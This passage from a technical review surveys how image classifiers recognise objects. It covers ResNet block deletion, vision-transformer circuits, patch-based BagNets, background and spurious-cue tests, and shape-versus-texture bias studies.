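Here yᵢ₋₁ is what the block receives and fᵢ is what its own layers compute. Deleting the block removes fᵢ, so yᵢ₋₁ passes on unchanged. For most blocks, this made no noticeable difference. Deleting one of the few blocks that shrink the maps had only a modest effect. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet gave similar results, except that the shrinking blocks mattered more.

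The complete 54-block network had an error of 6.10%. With 10 blocks deleted at random, the error was about 20%, and with 20 deleted it was far worse. Veit and colleagues call the drop in performance up to 10 blocks slight, which understates a tripling of the error, though guessing would give 90%. They also swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks, which put some late operations before early ones. The error rose smoothly as the order became more scrambled, instead of jumping to the level of guessing. If each block needed finished parts from the block before, reordering should have ruined the network's accuracy.

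Their explanation starts by writing out the formula for two blocks:

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

Information can pass through both blocks, through either one alone or through neither, which makes four paths. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ. Deleting one block closes half of all the paths, but it closes few of the short ones. When d of n blocks are missing, the fraction of paths through x blocks that remain open is

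C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks out of n. For the 54-block network, deleting one block leaves open 91% of the paths that pass through 5 blocks and 69% of those that pass through 17. Deleting ten leaves 34% and 1.5%.

Short paths seem to matter most. Veit and colleagues measured how strongly the training signal reaches the input along paths of different lengths. Nearly all of it came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. They also trained a new network with a random 23 of the 54 blocks active at each step, so that it used mainly these paths. Its error was 5.96%, about the same as the original network's.

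Even "relatively shallow" paths are deep enough to combine edges into curves and curves into wheels. A path through 5 to 17 blocks contains 10 to 34 layers, while AlexNet has only eight in total. The deletion results are evidence against a strict chain of 54 stages, but not against assembly over fewer steps.

### Refining one estimate over several layers

A ResNet consists of a few stages, each a run of blocks whose maps have the same size and number. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) propose that the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and the apparently dispensable blocks after it improve that estimate. On this view, a new level of features begins only with the next stage, where the size of the maps changes.

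This would explain Veit and colleagues' results well. Deleting a block would leave a slightly worse estimate of the same features, which the next block could still use. They swapped only blocks with matching map sizes, so the swaps would change only the order of the corrections within a stage. Deleting a block that changes the map size would do the most harm, as they found.

In mathematical terms, the proposal is that

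E[aᵢᵏ − Aᵢ] = 0

where aᵢᵏ is the value of feature i after block k, Aᵢ is the value towards which the stage is converging, and E is the average over images. The early estimates may be inaccurate for a single image, but they should not be systematically too high or too low. Greff and colleagues checked this on 5000 ImageNet photographs with a 50-layer ResNet. The average error was close to zero in the first three of its four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage, the early blocks gave values that were too low.

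The test is weaker than it looks. Greff and colleagues acknowledge that batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales activations during training, may keep a block's average contribution near zero. If they took the stage's last output as the final value, the spread would also tend to shrink even if the blocks' additions were unrelated, because fewer additions remain after each block.

In the first stage of a 50-layer ResNet, the nine image patches that most strongly activate one unit after the first block show three light sources and six specular highlights, the bright spots where a shiny surface reflects light. After later blocks, eight of the nine are highlights. The unit has become more selective, apparently by using the surrounding context, rather than turning into a detector for something larger. One unit is little evidence, although Greff and colleagues report similar behaviour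 throughout the network. They also cite work in which the blocks of a stage shared weights, sometimes with little loss of accuracy, which would be odd if each block built a different kind of feature.

Greff and colleagues keep the hierarchy but assign its levels to stages rather than individual layers. They point out that its defenders never strictly claimed one level of features per layer. On their account, a 50-layer ResNet has four levels, so a gallery that showed a new kind of feature at every layer would misrepresent how that network works.

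### How assembly and redundancy can coexist

InceptionV1 has no skip connections, so the best circuits and the deletion results come from different kinds of network. The two sets of results are compatible even within a single ResNet. In the formula for two blocks, the second block receives y₀ + f₁(y₀). It can build on the first block's output, f₁(y₀), which also continues unchanged towards the class scores.

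Suppose three blocks in a ResNet each add 2 points to the score for "dog", for a total of 6. Block 10 detects fur, block 20 detects a snout, and block 30 detects a head, partly from the snout. The best competing class scores 2.5. Deleting block 20 removes its own 2 points and, say, half of block 30's, so the score for "dog" falls to 3. The network still classifies the image as "dog", even though block 30 depends on block 20 to detect the head.

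Reading the weights into the head unit reveals the assembly in this network, and deleting blocks shows that the network can still give the right answer without it. Measuring accuracy after the deletions would not reveal the assembly on its own.

### Circuits in vision transformers

Vision transformers have skip connections around every attention layer and every feed-forward network. Each of these adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so a feature from the second layer can still influence the ninth directly. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) derives a simple measure of this influence. It uses transcoders, separate models that learn to imitate a feed-forward network with a large set of features, of which only some are active at a time. An early feature j contributes to a later feature i by

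contribution = zⱼ × (dⱼ · eᵢ)

where zⱼ is how active feature j is in the image, dⱼ is the pattern of numbers it adds to the stream, and eᵢ is the pattern to which feature i responds. The dot product dⱼ · eᵢ plays the part of a weight between the two, although they may be many layers apart.

Work of this kind is newer in vision than in language models, and *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) still described it as limited. The most direct comparison with InceptionV1 comes from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, which traced connections between features found by its sparse autoencoders. In the fourth layer of an ordinary classifier, a feature for upward-bulging curves drew on lines and simpler curves, which drew on lines and colour contrasts. The sequence is much the same in InceptionV1, which has a very different architecture.

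The study also traced how a photograph of a Granny Smith apple led to its class score. Features for the colour green dominated the first six layers, followed by features for round shapes and then round fruit. Near the end, a feature specific to Granny Smiths combined colour and shape. This progression runs from simple to complex, but green is a property of an apple rather than a part of it, like a wheel on a car. Many of the strongest links also joined nearly identical features, which suggests that much of the information passed between layers stays the same.

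The researchers tested the circuits on 1500 ImageNet photographs by keeping only the chosen features. In the ordinary classifier, these features accounted for 94.1% of the class score, averaged over circuits of different sizes, compared with 30.2% for randomly chosen features. When the researchers removed the chosen features from one layer, the chosen features in later layers fell by an average of 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. The circuits therefore account for the final score very well, but the evidence for the individual steps between layers is weaker.

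To keep the circuits small, the method averages each feature over all the patches of the image. A circuit for "freight car" contained features for a container, a wheel and graffiti, but the averages cannot show whether the wheel has to be underneath the container, and they would not distinguish units A and B from the invented example.

The graffiti shows that a network can assemble an object from things that are not parts of it. The researchers removed features like this one for seven classes known to have misleading cues. Accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%, but the network got better at telling images of the real object from images with only the misleading cue. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

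*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied transcoders to Gemma-3-4b-it, a Google model that takes both images and text. The method computes a graph of contributions for one prompt at a time, and human experts derive the final circuit from it. Because the method holds the attention weights fixed at their values for that prompt, the graph can show which information reached a feature but not why attention selected that information. In a transformer, that selection may be an important part of how later features are built from earlier ones.

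Other studies start from a class and look for the smallest set of connections that can still recognise it. The conference abstract *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* scores how well such a circuit can replace the network's original class unit. A median of 5.0% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the full network's score. Pairs of circuits shared anywhere from less than 1% to more than 99% of their connections. Andrade (2025) likewise found substantial sharing between circuits for different categories.

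Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, did something similar for vision transformers. For each class, they took up to 128 photographs that the network classified correctly and used an image generator to paint over the object in a copy of each, leaving the background. They then tested the connections between attention heads and feed-forward networks one at a time, leaving a connection out of the circuit if replacing its signal with the one from the painted-over copy had little effect on the class score. In ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for near-perfect accuracy on the chosen class.

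Circuits for related classes overlapped. For example, the circuits for two breeds of corgi shared many more connections with each other than with the circuit for a revolver. But the smallest units in these circuits are whole attention heads and feed-forward networks, each of which handles many features. The circuits therefore show where information about corgis travels, but not whether the network assembles a corgi from ears and legs. The method also leaves out connections that carry only background information, because the background is the same in both versions of a photograph.

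When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search for the same class with different photographs, they found different circuits, though pairs of circuits shared 60% to 80% of their combined connections. They interpret this as redundancy in the network, with several partly overlapping circuits able to do the same job. If they are right, a circuit found for a class is one way the network can reach its answer, and there may be others that use different features.

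## Whether local patches and backgrounds are enough to classify

Two groups have built classifiers that discard some or all of the information about how an image's parts are arranged, and both came close to the accuracy of ordinary networks of their time. These classifiers should have done badly on ImageNet if a network has to assemble a head, a body and legs to recognise a dog. Other researchers have altered the photographs instead of the network, for example by pasting an object onto another background, to find out what the network's classification depends on.

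### Texture as correlations between feature maps

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, described the texture of an image by recording which features of a layer occur together. For two units i and j in the same layer, they multiply the two maps position by position and add up the products:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ FᵢₖFⱼₖ

where Fᵢₖ is the activation of unit i at position k. The table of these sums for all pairs of units is called the Gram matrix. Suppose a layer has only two units, one for stripes and one for the colour orange, and each map has four positions.

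| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Orange | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The sum for stripes with orange is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. The sum for stripes with themselves is 4 + 1 = 5, and the sum for orange with itself is 1 + 9 = 10. Swapping position 1 with position 4 and position 2 with position 3 in both maps changes none of these sums. If only the orange moves to the two positions without stripes, the sum for stripes with orange falls to 0. The description therefore records that the stripes are orange, but not where they are in the image.

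To see what the description preserves, Gatys and colleagues started from noise and changed the pixels until the Gram matrices in several layers of VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16, matched those of a given image. For an ordinary photograph, this preserved small regions but lost the overall arrangement. Matching more layers preserved larger regions, because deeper units have larger receptive fields.

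Convincing synthetic textures are not strong evidence about what a network has learned. *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) produced them with a single layer of random filters, although Gatys and colleagues had failed to do so using VGG-19 with random weights.

Gatys and colleagues computed the Gram matrix of every ImageNet training photograph and trained a linear classifier to identify the object from it. Accuracy rose from layer to layer. With the last pooling layer, the correct class was among the five highest-scoring ones for 87.7% of test photographs, compared with 88.6% for the complete network. They explain that a classifier can do without positions because a convolutional layer responds to an object in the same way wherever it is, and the correct label doesn't depend on the object's position either.

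VGG-19 may still need shape. By the rule for receptive fields, a unit in its last pooling layer has a field 268 pixels wide, which is wider than the photograph. Such a unit might respond to a dog only when the dog's parts are in the right places. The Gram matrix would preserve that response, because it discards the positions of features within a layer's maps but not any arrangement that a single feature has detected.

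### Classifying by small patches

A stricter test must limit the receptive fields themselves. Brendel and Bethge (2019) did this in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* with a family of networks called BagNets. They replaced most of the width-3 filters in ResNet-50 with width-1 filters, so that even units in the last convolutional layer receive input from only a small square of the photograph. A BagNet classifies a photograph in four steps.

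1. It converts each small patch into 2048 numbers, without using anything outside the patch.
2. It computes a score for every class from these numbers, as a weighted sum.
3. It averages each class's scores over all the patches.
4. It converts the averages into probabilities with softmax.

Suppose a photograph has three patches that score 6, 0 and 3 for "tench", a kind of fish, and 1, 2 and 3 for "goldfish". The averages are 3 and 2, so the BagNet classifies the photograph as "tench", and rearranging the patches would not change the result. Brendel and Bethge write that, for such a model, five unconnected wheels would be stronger evidence of a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

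With patches 17 pixels wide, each covering about 0.6% of the photograph, the top-5 accuracy was 80.5%, similar to AlexNet's. With patches 33 pixels wide, each covering about 2%, it was 87.6%, only a point below the figure Gatys and colleagues gave for VGG-19. Counting the patches that look like a class works almost as well as using their exact scores. When Brendel and Bethge replaced each patch's score with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 otherwise, accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points with the right threshold.

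Because the final score is an average, one can calculate exactly how much each patch contributed to it. The patches with the highest scores for "tench" often show fingers against a greenish background, since people photograph this fish while holding it as a trophy. Patches of text raise the score for "book jacket", and the edge where a suit meets a neck raises the score for "groom".

Some of this evidence is local shape rather than texture. BagNets recognise flamingos by their beaks and many animals by their eyes or legs. Burgert and colleagues likewise conclude from patch-shuffling tests that older convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape. BagNets show that a network can classify ImageNet images fairly accurately without global shape, but they provide little evidence about whether networks rely on texture or local shape.

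### Comparison with ordinary networks

One classifier's success with patches alone doesn't prove that other networks also rely only on patches. A photograph of a car contains wheels, headlights and the outline of the whole car, and any of these might be enough to identify it, so another network could still use the outline. Brendel and Bethge therefore also tested ordinary networks directly.

Brendel and Bethge first scrambled photographs using Gatys and colleagues' method. VGG-16 still reached 79.4% accuracy, down from 90.1% on the originals, although people find the scrambled images much harder to recognise. Its error rate doubled, though Brendel and Bethge call it "little affected". The method also matches activations in a VGG network's layers, so it may preserve the very properties that VGG-16 uses. It does not work for ResNets or DenseNets (another family of deep networks), so there is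 no equivalent result for them.

Their second test measured whether distant parts of a photograph affect the score independently. Suppose a photograph scores 10 for "bicycle", and covering either wheel alone lowers the score to 7. In a BagNet, covering both lowers it to 4, because the two losses simply add up. A network that needs both wheels in the right arrangement might lose 5 points as soon as one is missing and nothing more when the other goes. In general, a BagNet satisfies

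s(x) − s(x with all parts covered) = Σᵢ [s(x) − s(x with part i covered)]

as long as the covered parts are further apart than the width of its patches. Brendel and Bethge covered about a quarter of each photograph with spaced squares and measured the correlation between the two sides of this equation. In VGG-16, parts more than 30 pixels apart interacted only weakly. The interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

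A network can have weak interactions and still use position. VGG-16's first fully connected layer has separate weights for every position in the map below it, so it could give a wheel more weight at the bottom of a photograph than at the top, and the losses would still add up.

They also covered the 100 small squares that mattered most to a BagNet with 17-pixel patches, about 13% of the photograph. The average probability of the leading class fell to 0.15 in VGG-16 and 0.37 in ResNet-152. When they chose the squares using the tested networks' own gradients, it fell only to 0.37 and 0.60. The BagNet identified the important regions better than gradients did, without access to either network. But this test can't distinguish a network that adds up eyes from one that needs them in the right place, because covering a dog's eyes would harm both.

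Brendel and Bethge conclude that many ImageNet networks follow a strategy like a BagNet's "at least in part", and that VGG-16 is particularly close to a BagNet. Their results support this conclusion, but they give weaker support to the suggestion in their abstract that deep networks improved on older patch-counting methods mostly through better fine-tuning, because they also found stronger interactions in deeper networks.

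A newer test uses images that a network cannot classify from local patches alone. For *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pairs of images, each pair showing two different objects built from the same 16 square tiles. For example, the tiles form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both images correctly. With nine categories, guessing would get about 1% of pairs right.

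BagNets scored near chance. An ordinary vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels recognised both images in 23.6% of pairs, while SigLIP, a transformer trained to match images with text, did so in 77.8%. Yet their ImageNet accuracies are similar, at 76.4% and 75.0%. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a network can use the arrangement of parts.

Doshi and colleagues also looked for the layers responsible in DINOv2, which scored 61.1%. They restricted attention in one layer at a time, letting each patch take information only from patches one or two steps away. The score fell sharply when they did this in the middle layers. Allowing only the more distant patches made little difference. DINOv2 can therefore combine distant parts, and does so mainly in its middle layers. These results don't show how much it relies on arrangement when it classifies a normal photograph,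 where the tiles alone may be enough to identify the object.

### Shortcut features

The fingers in the tench photographs are an example of what Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues call a shortcut feature in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), meaning one that helps a network on test images from the same source as its training images but fails when conditions change. For example, the network might label a photograph of someone holding a different fish "tench".

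Their toy example is a small, fully connected network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would work: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by location. Testing on new images that follow the same pattern cannot show which rule the network has learned. When the researchers moved the objects to other places, accuracy fell to chance, so the network had learned location. A visualisation would probably have revealed this, since an optimised image for "star" should be bright in two opposite corners.

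In photographs, shortcuts usually come from real regularities. Cows tend to stand on grass, and networks often fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from some hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, and could then base its predictions on how common pneumonia was there. A visualisation that highlighted the token could have alerted a doctor who recognised it. A visualisation of grass, like the one from Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet, is less informative because it does not show whether the network relies on grass to identify cows.

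Geirhos and colleagues argue that researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut explains its performance equally well. Good results on ImageNet do not show that a network recognises objects by shape, because people may do equally well by a different method. Their rule about the burden of proof is sensible, but it is not evidence that a particular network uses a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues go too far when they cite BagNets for the claim that networks seem to rely mostly on "counting texture patches". Brendel and Bethge drew a weaker conclusion, and much of what their patches show is not texture.

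The definition of a shortcut also depends on what people intend the network to learn. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that the field still has no unified formal definition. Geirhos and colleagues count a cat's fur as a shortcut when the network uses it alone and ignores the cat's shape, even though fur is part of the cat and a sofa in the background is not. Backgrounds are a clearer test because they are not part of the object.

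### Replacing the background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. They cut the objects out of 450 test photographs per class and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Pasting itself damages a photograph, so they compared two pasted versions, one with a background from a photograph of the same class and one with a background from a photograph of a random class. The difference in accuracy measures the effect of the background's content.

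| Images | ResNet-50's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% |

This ResNet-50 was trained on all of ImageNet. The misleading background lowered its accuracy by 6 percentage points, and the largest drop among the ImageNet-trained networks was about 14 points. Networks trained only on the nine broad classes lost 13 to 22 points. Xiao and colleagues tested whether the finer classes or the larger training set explained the difference and found that neither explained much of it.

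For 87.5% of the objects, they also found at least one background that made the network name the background's class instead of the object's, though this is a worst case from a search through many backgrounds. They report that a network trained on the nine classes needed the background for about 35% of photographs, meaning that it classified the original correctly but failed when the object was on a random background. This figure includes failures caused by the pasting, which lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 14 points even with a suitable background, so it probably overstates how often the network needed the background.

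Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks extract more information from backgrounds alone, but misleading backgrounds affect them less. A network trained on objects with random backgrounds was 17.3 points more accurate on such images than one trained on the original photographs, but somewhat less accurate on the originals.

A gallery of unit visualisations could not have provided these measurements. Heatmaps of the pixels that affect the answer came closer. In two examples, they highlighted more of the object for the network trained with random backgrounds than for the ordinary one. But two examples cannot show how often the ordinary network would give a wrong answer.

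### Finding shortcuts with visualisations

Background swaps show that something in the background matters, but not what it is. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) used visualisations to find specific cues. They examined an adversarially trained ResNet-50, looking at units in the last layer before the class scores. For each class, they multiplied each unit's average activation by its weight in the class score and selected the five units with the largest products. Selecting units this way addresses the weakness of an ordinary gallery, which shows what a unit detects but not whether the classification uses it.

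Five online workers then judged whether each unit responded to the object or to something else. They used the photographs that activated the unit most, heatmaps, and copies of the photographs optimised to activate it even more. They judged 160 of the 1160 cases to be spurious, and these came from 93 of the 232 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were spurious. Half of the selection process favoured classes with unusually high accuracy and the other half classes with unusually low accuracy, so these shares may not hold for ImageNet as a whole.

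In one case, a unit's heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, so the heatmap could not show which of them the unit detected. Optimising the photograph settled the question, because it strengthened the wires and not the cougar. Olah and colleagues had claimed this kind of separation as an advantage of optimisation.

Singla and Feizi added mild noise to the regions that the units had marked, to check whether an ordinary ResNet-50 used the same cues. For "drake", the male duck, the network was 95.4% accurate on the unaltered photographs. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on the bird's features lowered it by at most 4.6. Averaged over classes, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on the objects.

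Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, set a stricter standard. They call a spurious feature harmful if it produces the class answer even when the object is absent. Their method splits a class score into a constant and a sum of contributions:

score = constant + Σₗ αₗ(x)

Each αₗ comes from a mixture of last-layer units whose contributions to the score tend to vary together across the class's training photographs. The program starts from a plain grey image and changes it, within a fixed limit, to maximise one αₗ. If the result shows only a bird feeder but the network confidently classifies it as a hummingbird, the feeder is probably a harmful feature.

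A feeder was visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training photographs, and part of one in another 15%. Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds. Four networks classified these photographs as hummingbirds, even some that showed bees on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The researchers found other such features in the same way, including graffiti for "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves for "koala". Screening all 1000 classes took one person about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 features in 233 classes remained.

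These cases show that feature visualisation can reveal a shortcut, but they depended on unusual choices. The pictures came from an adversarially trained network, because an ordinary one would have produced meaningless noise. They also showed mixtures of units, and when Neuhaus and colleagues looked at the five most important single units for "hummingbird" in Singla and Feizi's network, none revealed the feeder. They treated the picture as a hypothesis and confirmed it on ordinary networks with real photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues say that the most strongly activating photographs would in principle have been enough to find the features, but that the optimised images help to judge how harmful those features are.

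They turned 100 of the features into a test called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each that show the cue without the object. The score is the chance that a network gives the class a higher probability for a photograph of the object than for one of the cue alone. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Spurious ImageNet score |
|---|---|---|---|
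| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | A larger version of ImageNet, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| EVA-G CLIP | Other large image collections | 89.8% | 0.919 |

Bird feeders have their own label in the larger version of ImageNet, which probably explains some of the improvement. Neuhaus and colleagues kept only test photographs that at least two of four networks had misclassified. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was one of the four, so this selection partly explains its low score.

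A shortcut may also have no single location in a network. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, compared training on data that contains a misleading cue with training on clean data, and measured how much each layer contributed to the loss of accuracy. The effect was spread over the whole network, with early layers contributing mostly by encoding the cue and deep layers mostly by losing information about the object. Pictures of units may show the cue, but they are unlikely to show that information about the object is missing.

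### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Xiao and colleagues swapped in either a suitable background or a random one. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) varied the mismatch gradually. They took the weights that ten networks use to compute each class's score and treated classes with similar weights as close. They then pasted objects onto backgrounds from increasingly distant classes and tested 35 networks, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP.

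Every network became less accurate as the distance grew, by about 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and the most distant backgrounds. Accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower for objects on plain backgrounds than for the original photographs. When the object was painted over and only the background remained, six representative networks still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1000 classes. These networks therefore rely mainly on the object, but the background also affects their accuracy substantially.

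The steady decline in accuracy with distance depends partly on how one measures distance. It also appeared when the distances came from networks trained without labels and then given classifiers, but not when they were based on word meanings. For a minority of backgrounds, mostly scenes with people or man-made things, accuracy rose with distance.

Bersch and colleagues also examined the errors of one vision transformer, ViT-B/16. In some cases, the model gave the wrong answer even though many individual patches indicated the correct object. The correct class was among the five highest-scoring classes in 98.7% of these cases. A picture of the units active in those patches would show the right object and would not reveal the error. However, most of the accuracy lost at greater distances came from images in which few patches indicated the object.

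Models that answer questions about images have similar weaknesses. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 which things commonly appear alongside an object, then used a detector to find photographs with and without these cues. They then asked several models whether the object was present. On everyday photographs, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0% of the time with the strongest cue and 67.6% without it. When the object was absent, the cue made the model 26 times more likely to report it. In a later version of the study, they added Qwen-3.5-9B, a 2026 model, and found significant effects in every model they tested.

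These comparisons use different photographs rather than edited copies of the same one. A fire hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or harder to see than one in a street, so the missing street may not fully explain the drop in recognition. Choosing the cue with the largest effect for each object also tends to inflate the effects, although they exceeded those in a random comparison. The false reports are more convincing evidence because the reported object is not in the photograph, so its size or visibility cannot explain the result.

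*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 kinds of misleading cue from real errors by GPT-4o and tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about them. The best model answered 37.1% correctly. Because the test draws on one model's mistakes, this figure shows that other models share many of them, but not how often they occur in normal use. Fine-tuning on artificial examples of such cues raised accuracy to 78.4%, even for kinds of cue not in the examples.

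Neither study used feature visualisation to find its cues, and a gallery of visualisations probably would not have revealed them. Hosseini and colleagues found the same bias in the part of the model that processes images, so a gallery might well contain a unit for streets. That unit would not be evidence of a mistake, because a model that describes photographs should detect streets. The mistake is reporting a hydrant because there is a street, which can only be discovered by checking the model's answers on streets without hydrants.

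## Whether networks depend on shape or on texture

A classifier that works from small patches may recognise a cat by its fur or by the outline of an ear. Ordinary photographs are a poor test of which it uses, because the two nearly always appear together. Geirhos and colleagues separated texture from shape with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Their results greatly weakened the belief that networks recognise objects by shape.

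### Cats with elephant skin

They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, in 16 everyday categories such as cat, car, bottle and elephant. The animal textures were typically close-ups of skin or fur, while the textures for manufactured objects were often pictures filled with many copies of the object. They kept only photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly.

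Geirhos and colleagues then used style transfer to combine object photographs with texture photographs. This technique optimises an image so that its Gram matrices (the feature correlations Gatys and colleagues used to describe texture) match those of the texture photograph, while its content features stay close to those of the object photograph. Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1280 in all, and excluded from the analysis those whose shape and texture came from the same category.

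Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for InceptionV1, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Even InceptionV1, the source of the gallery of object-like pictures, usually chose the texture over the shape.

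Geirhos and colleagues had first tested simpler images. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on line drawings. But networks often fail on images that differ greatly from their training data, so these failures did not prove that networks ignore shape. The team made cue-conflict images because they look more like photographs.

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, reached a related conclusion. They filled silhouettes with the surface texture of other objects, for example a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. The network seemed to make some use of shape when classifying manufactured objects, but little or none when classifying animals. It could not classify glass figurines or outline drawings, but it recognised some plain silhouettes.

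Those successes led Baker and colleagues to suspect that the network was using local pieces of contour. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from their group, describes how they scrambled the parts of silhouettes that the network had classified correctly. Scrambling destroys the overall shape but keeps many of the local edges. They concluded that networks have access to some local shape but not to global shape. This conclusion differs from the texture hypothesis, although people often cite the two papers together.

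### The shape-bias ratio

The percentages from the cue-conflict experiment are values of a measure called shape bias:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

Here N_shape is the number of images the network assigns to the shape's class, and N_texture is the number it assigns to the texture's class. Other answers are not counted. A network that gives 60 shape answers, 140 texture answers and 800 others has a shape bias of 60 / 200, or 30%. A network that gives 300 shape answers, 700 texture answers and no others has the same shape bias, although it recognises the shape five times as often.

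In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) report shape and texture choices separately. Their standard ResNet-50 chose the shape's class for 11.7% of cue-conflict images, the texture's class for 48.4%, and neither for the remaining 40%. Its shape bias, which counts only the images where it chose one of the two, was 19.5%.

Shape bias can also rise when a network gets no better at recognising shapes. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect how far an image had been rotated, then fitted it with a new classifier for ImageNet. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a similar network trained on labels in the usual way. It gave hardly any more shape answers than that network (14.2% compared with 13.5%). Its shape bias was higher because it gave fewer texture answers (29.8% compared with 48.2%).

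*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses the same formula but generally reports the median over categories, so its percentages are not directly comparable with ratios computed over all images at once.

### How training changes the preference

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether ResNet-50 could learn to use shape by replacing the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, fur no longer predicts "cat". A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on ImageNet. It was also more robust to most kinds of image distortion, but not to blurring.

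The network with the new preference was less accurate on ordinary photographs, classifying 60.2% of the ImageNet test photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard ResNet-50. Training on both collections and then fine-tuning on ImageNet raised accuracy to 76.7%, slightly above the standard network's.

The network's shape bias of 81% may partly reflect its use of local contours rather than whole outlines. When Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNets on the stylised images, top-5 accuracy on such images was 10.0% with 9-pixel patches but 48.9% with 33-pixel patches. Small regions of a stylised photograph therefore still contain useful evidence, and much of it is probably local contour, since the texture comes from an unrelated painting. Training on these images can reward a network for using a cat's ears and paws as well as its whole outline.

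Hermann and colleagues found a less artificial way to change the preference. Standard training cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as small as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. In a photograph of an animal, the piece may contain plenty of fur but little of the outline. When the researchers cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

Distorting colours, blurring images and adding noise raised it further. Combining these changes with larger random crops and longer training brought it to 62.2%. Shape answers increased from 11.7% to 38.3%, unlike in the rotation example. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

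The convolutional architecture does not seem to force networks to prefer texture. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on large letters made out of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. In another test, a ResNet-50 with local attention in place of its convolutions had a shape bias of 20.2%, close to the ordinary version's 23.2%. The preference for texture appears to come mainly from the training images and how the training program alters them.

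### Shape information inside the network

A network that classifies images by texture may still have information about shape in its layers. Hermann and colleagues tested this by recording a trained network's activations on cue-conflict images, then training simple classifiers to predict either the shape category or the texture category from those activations. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

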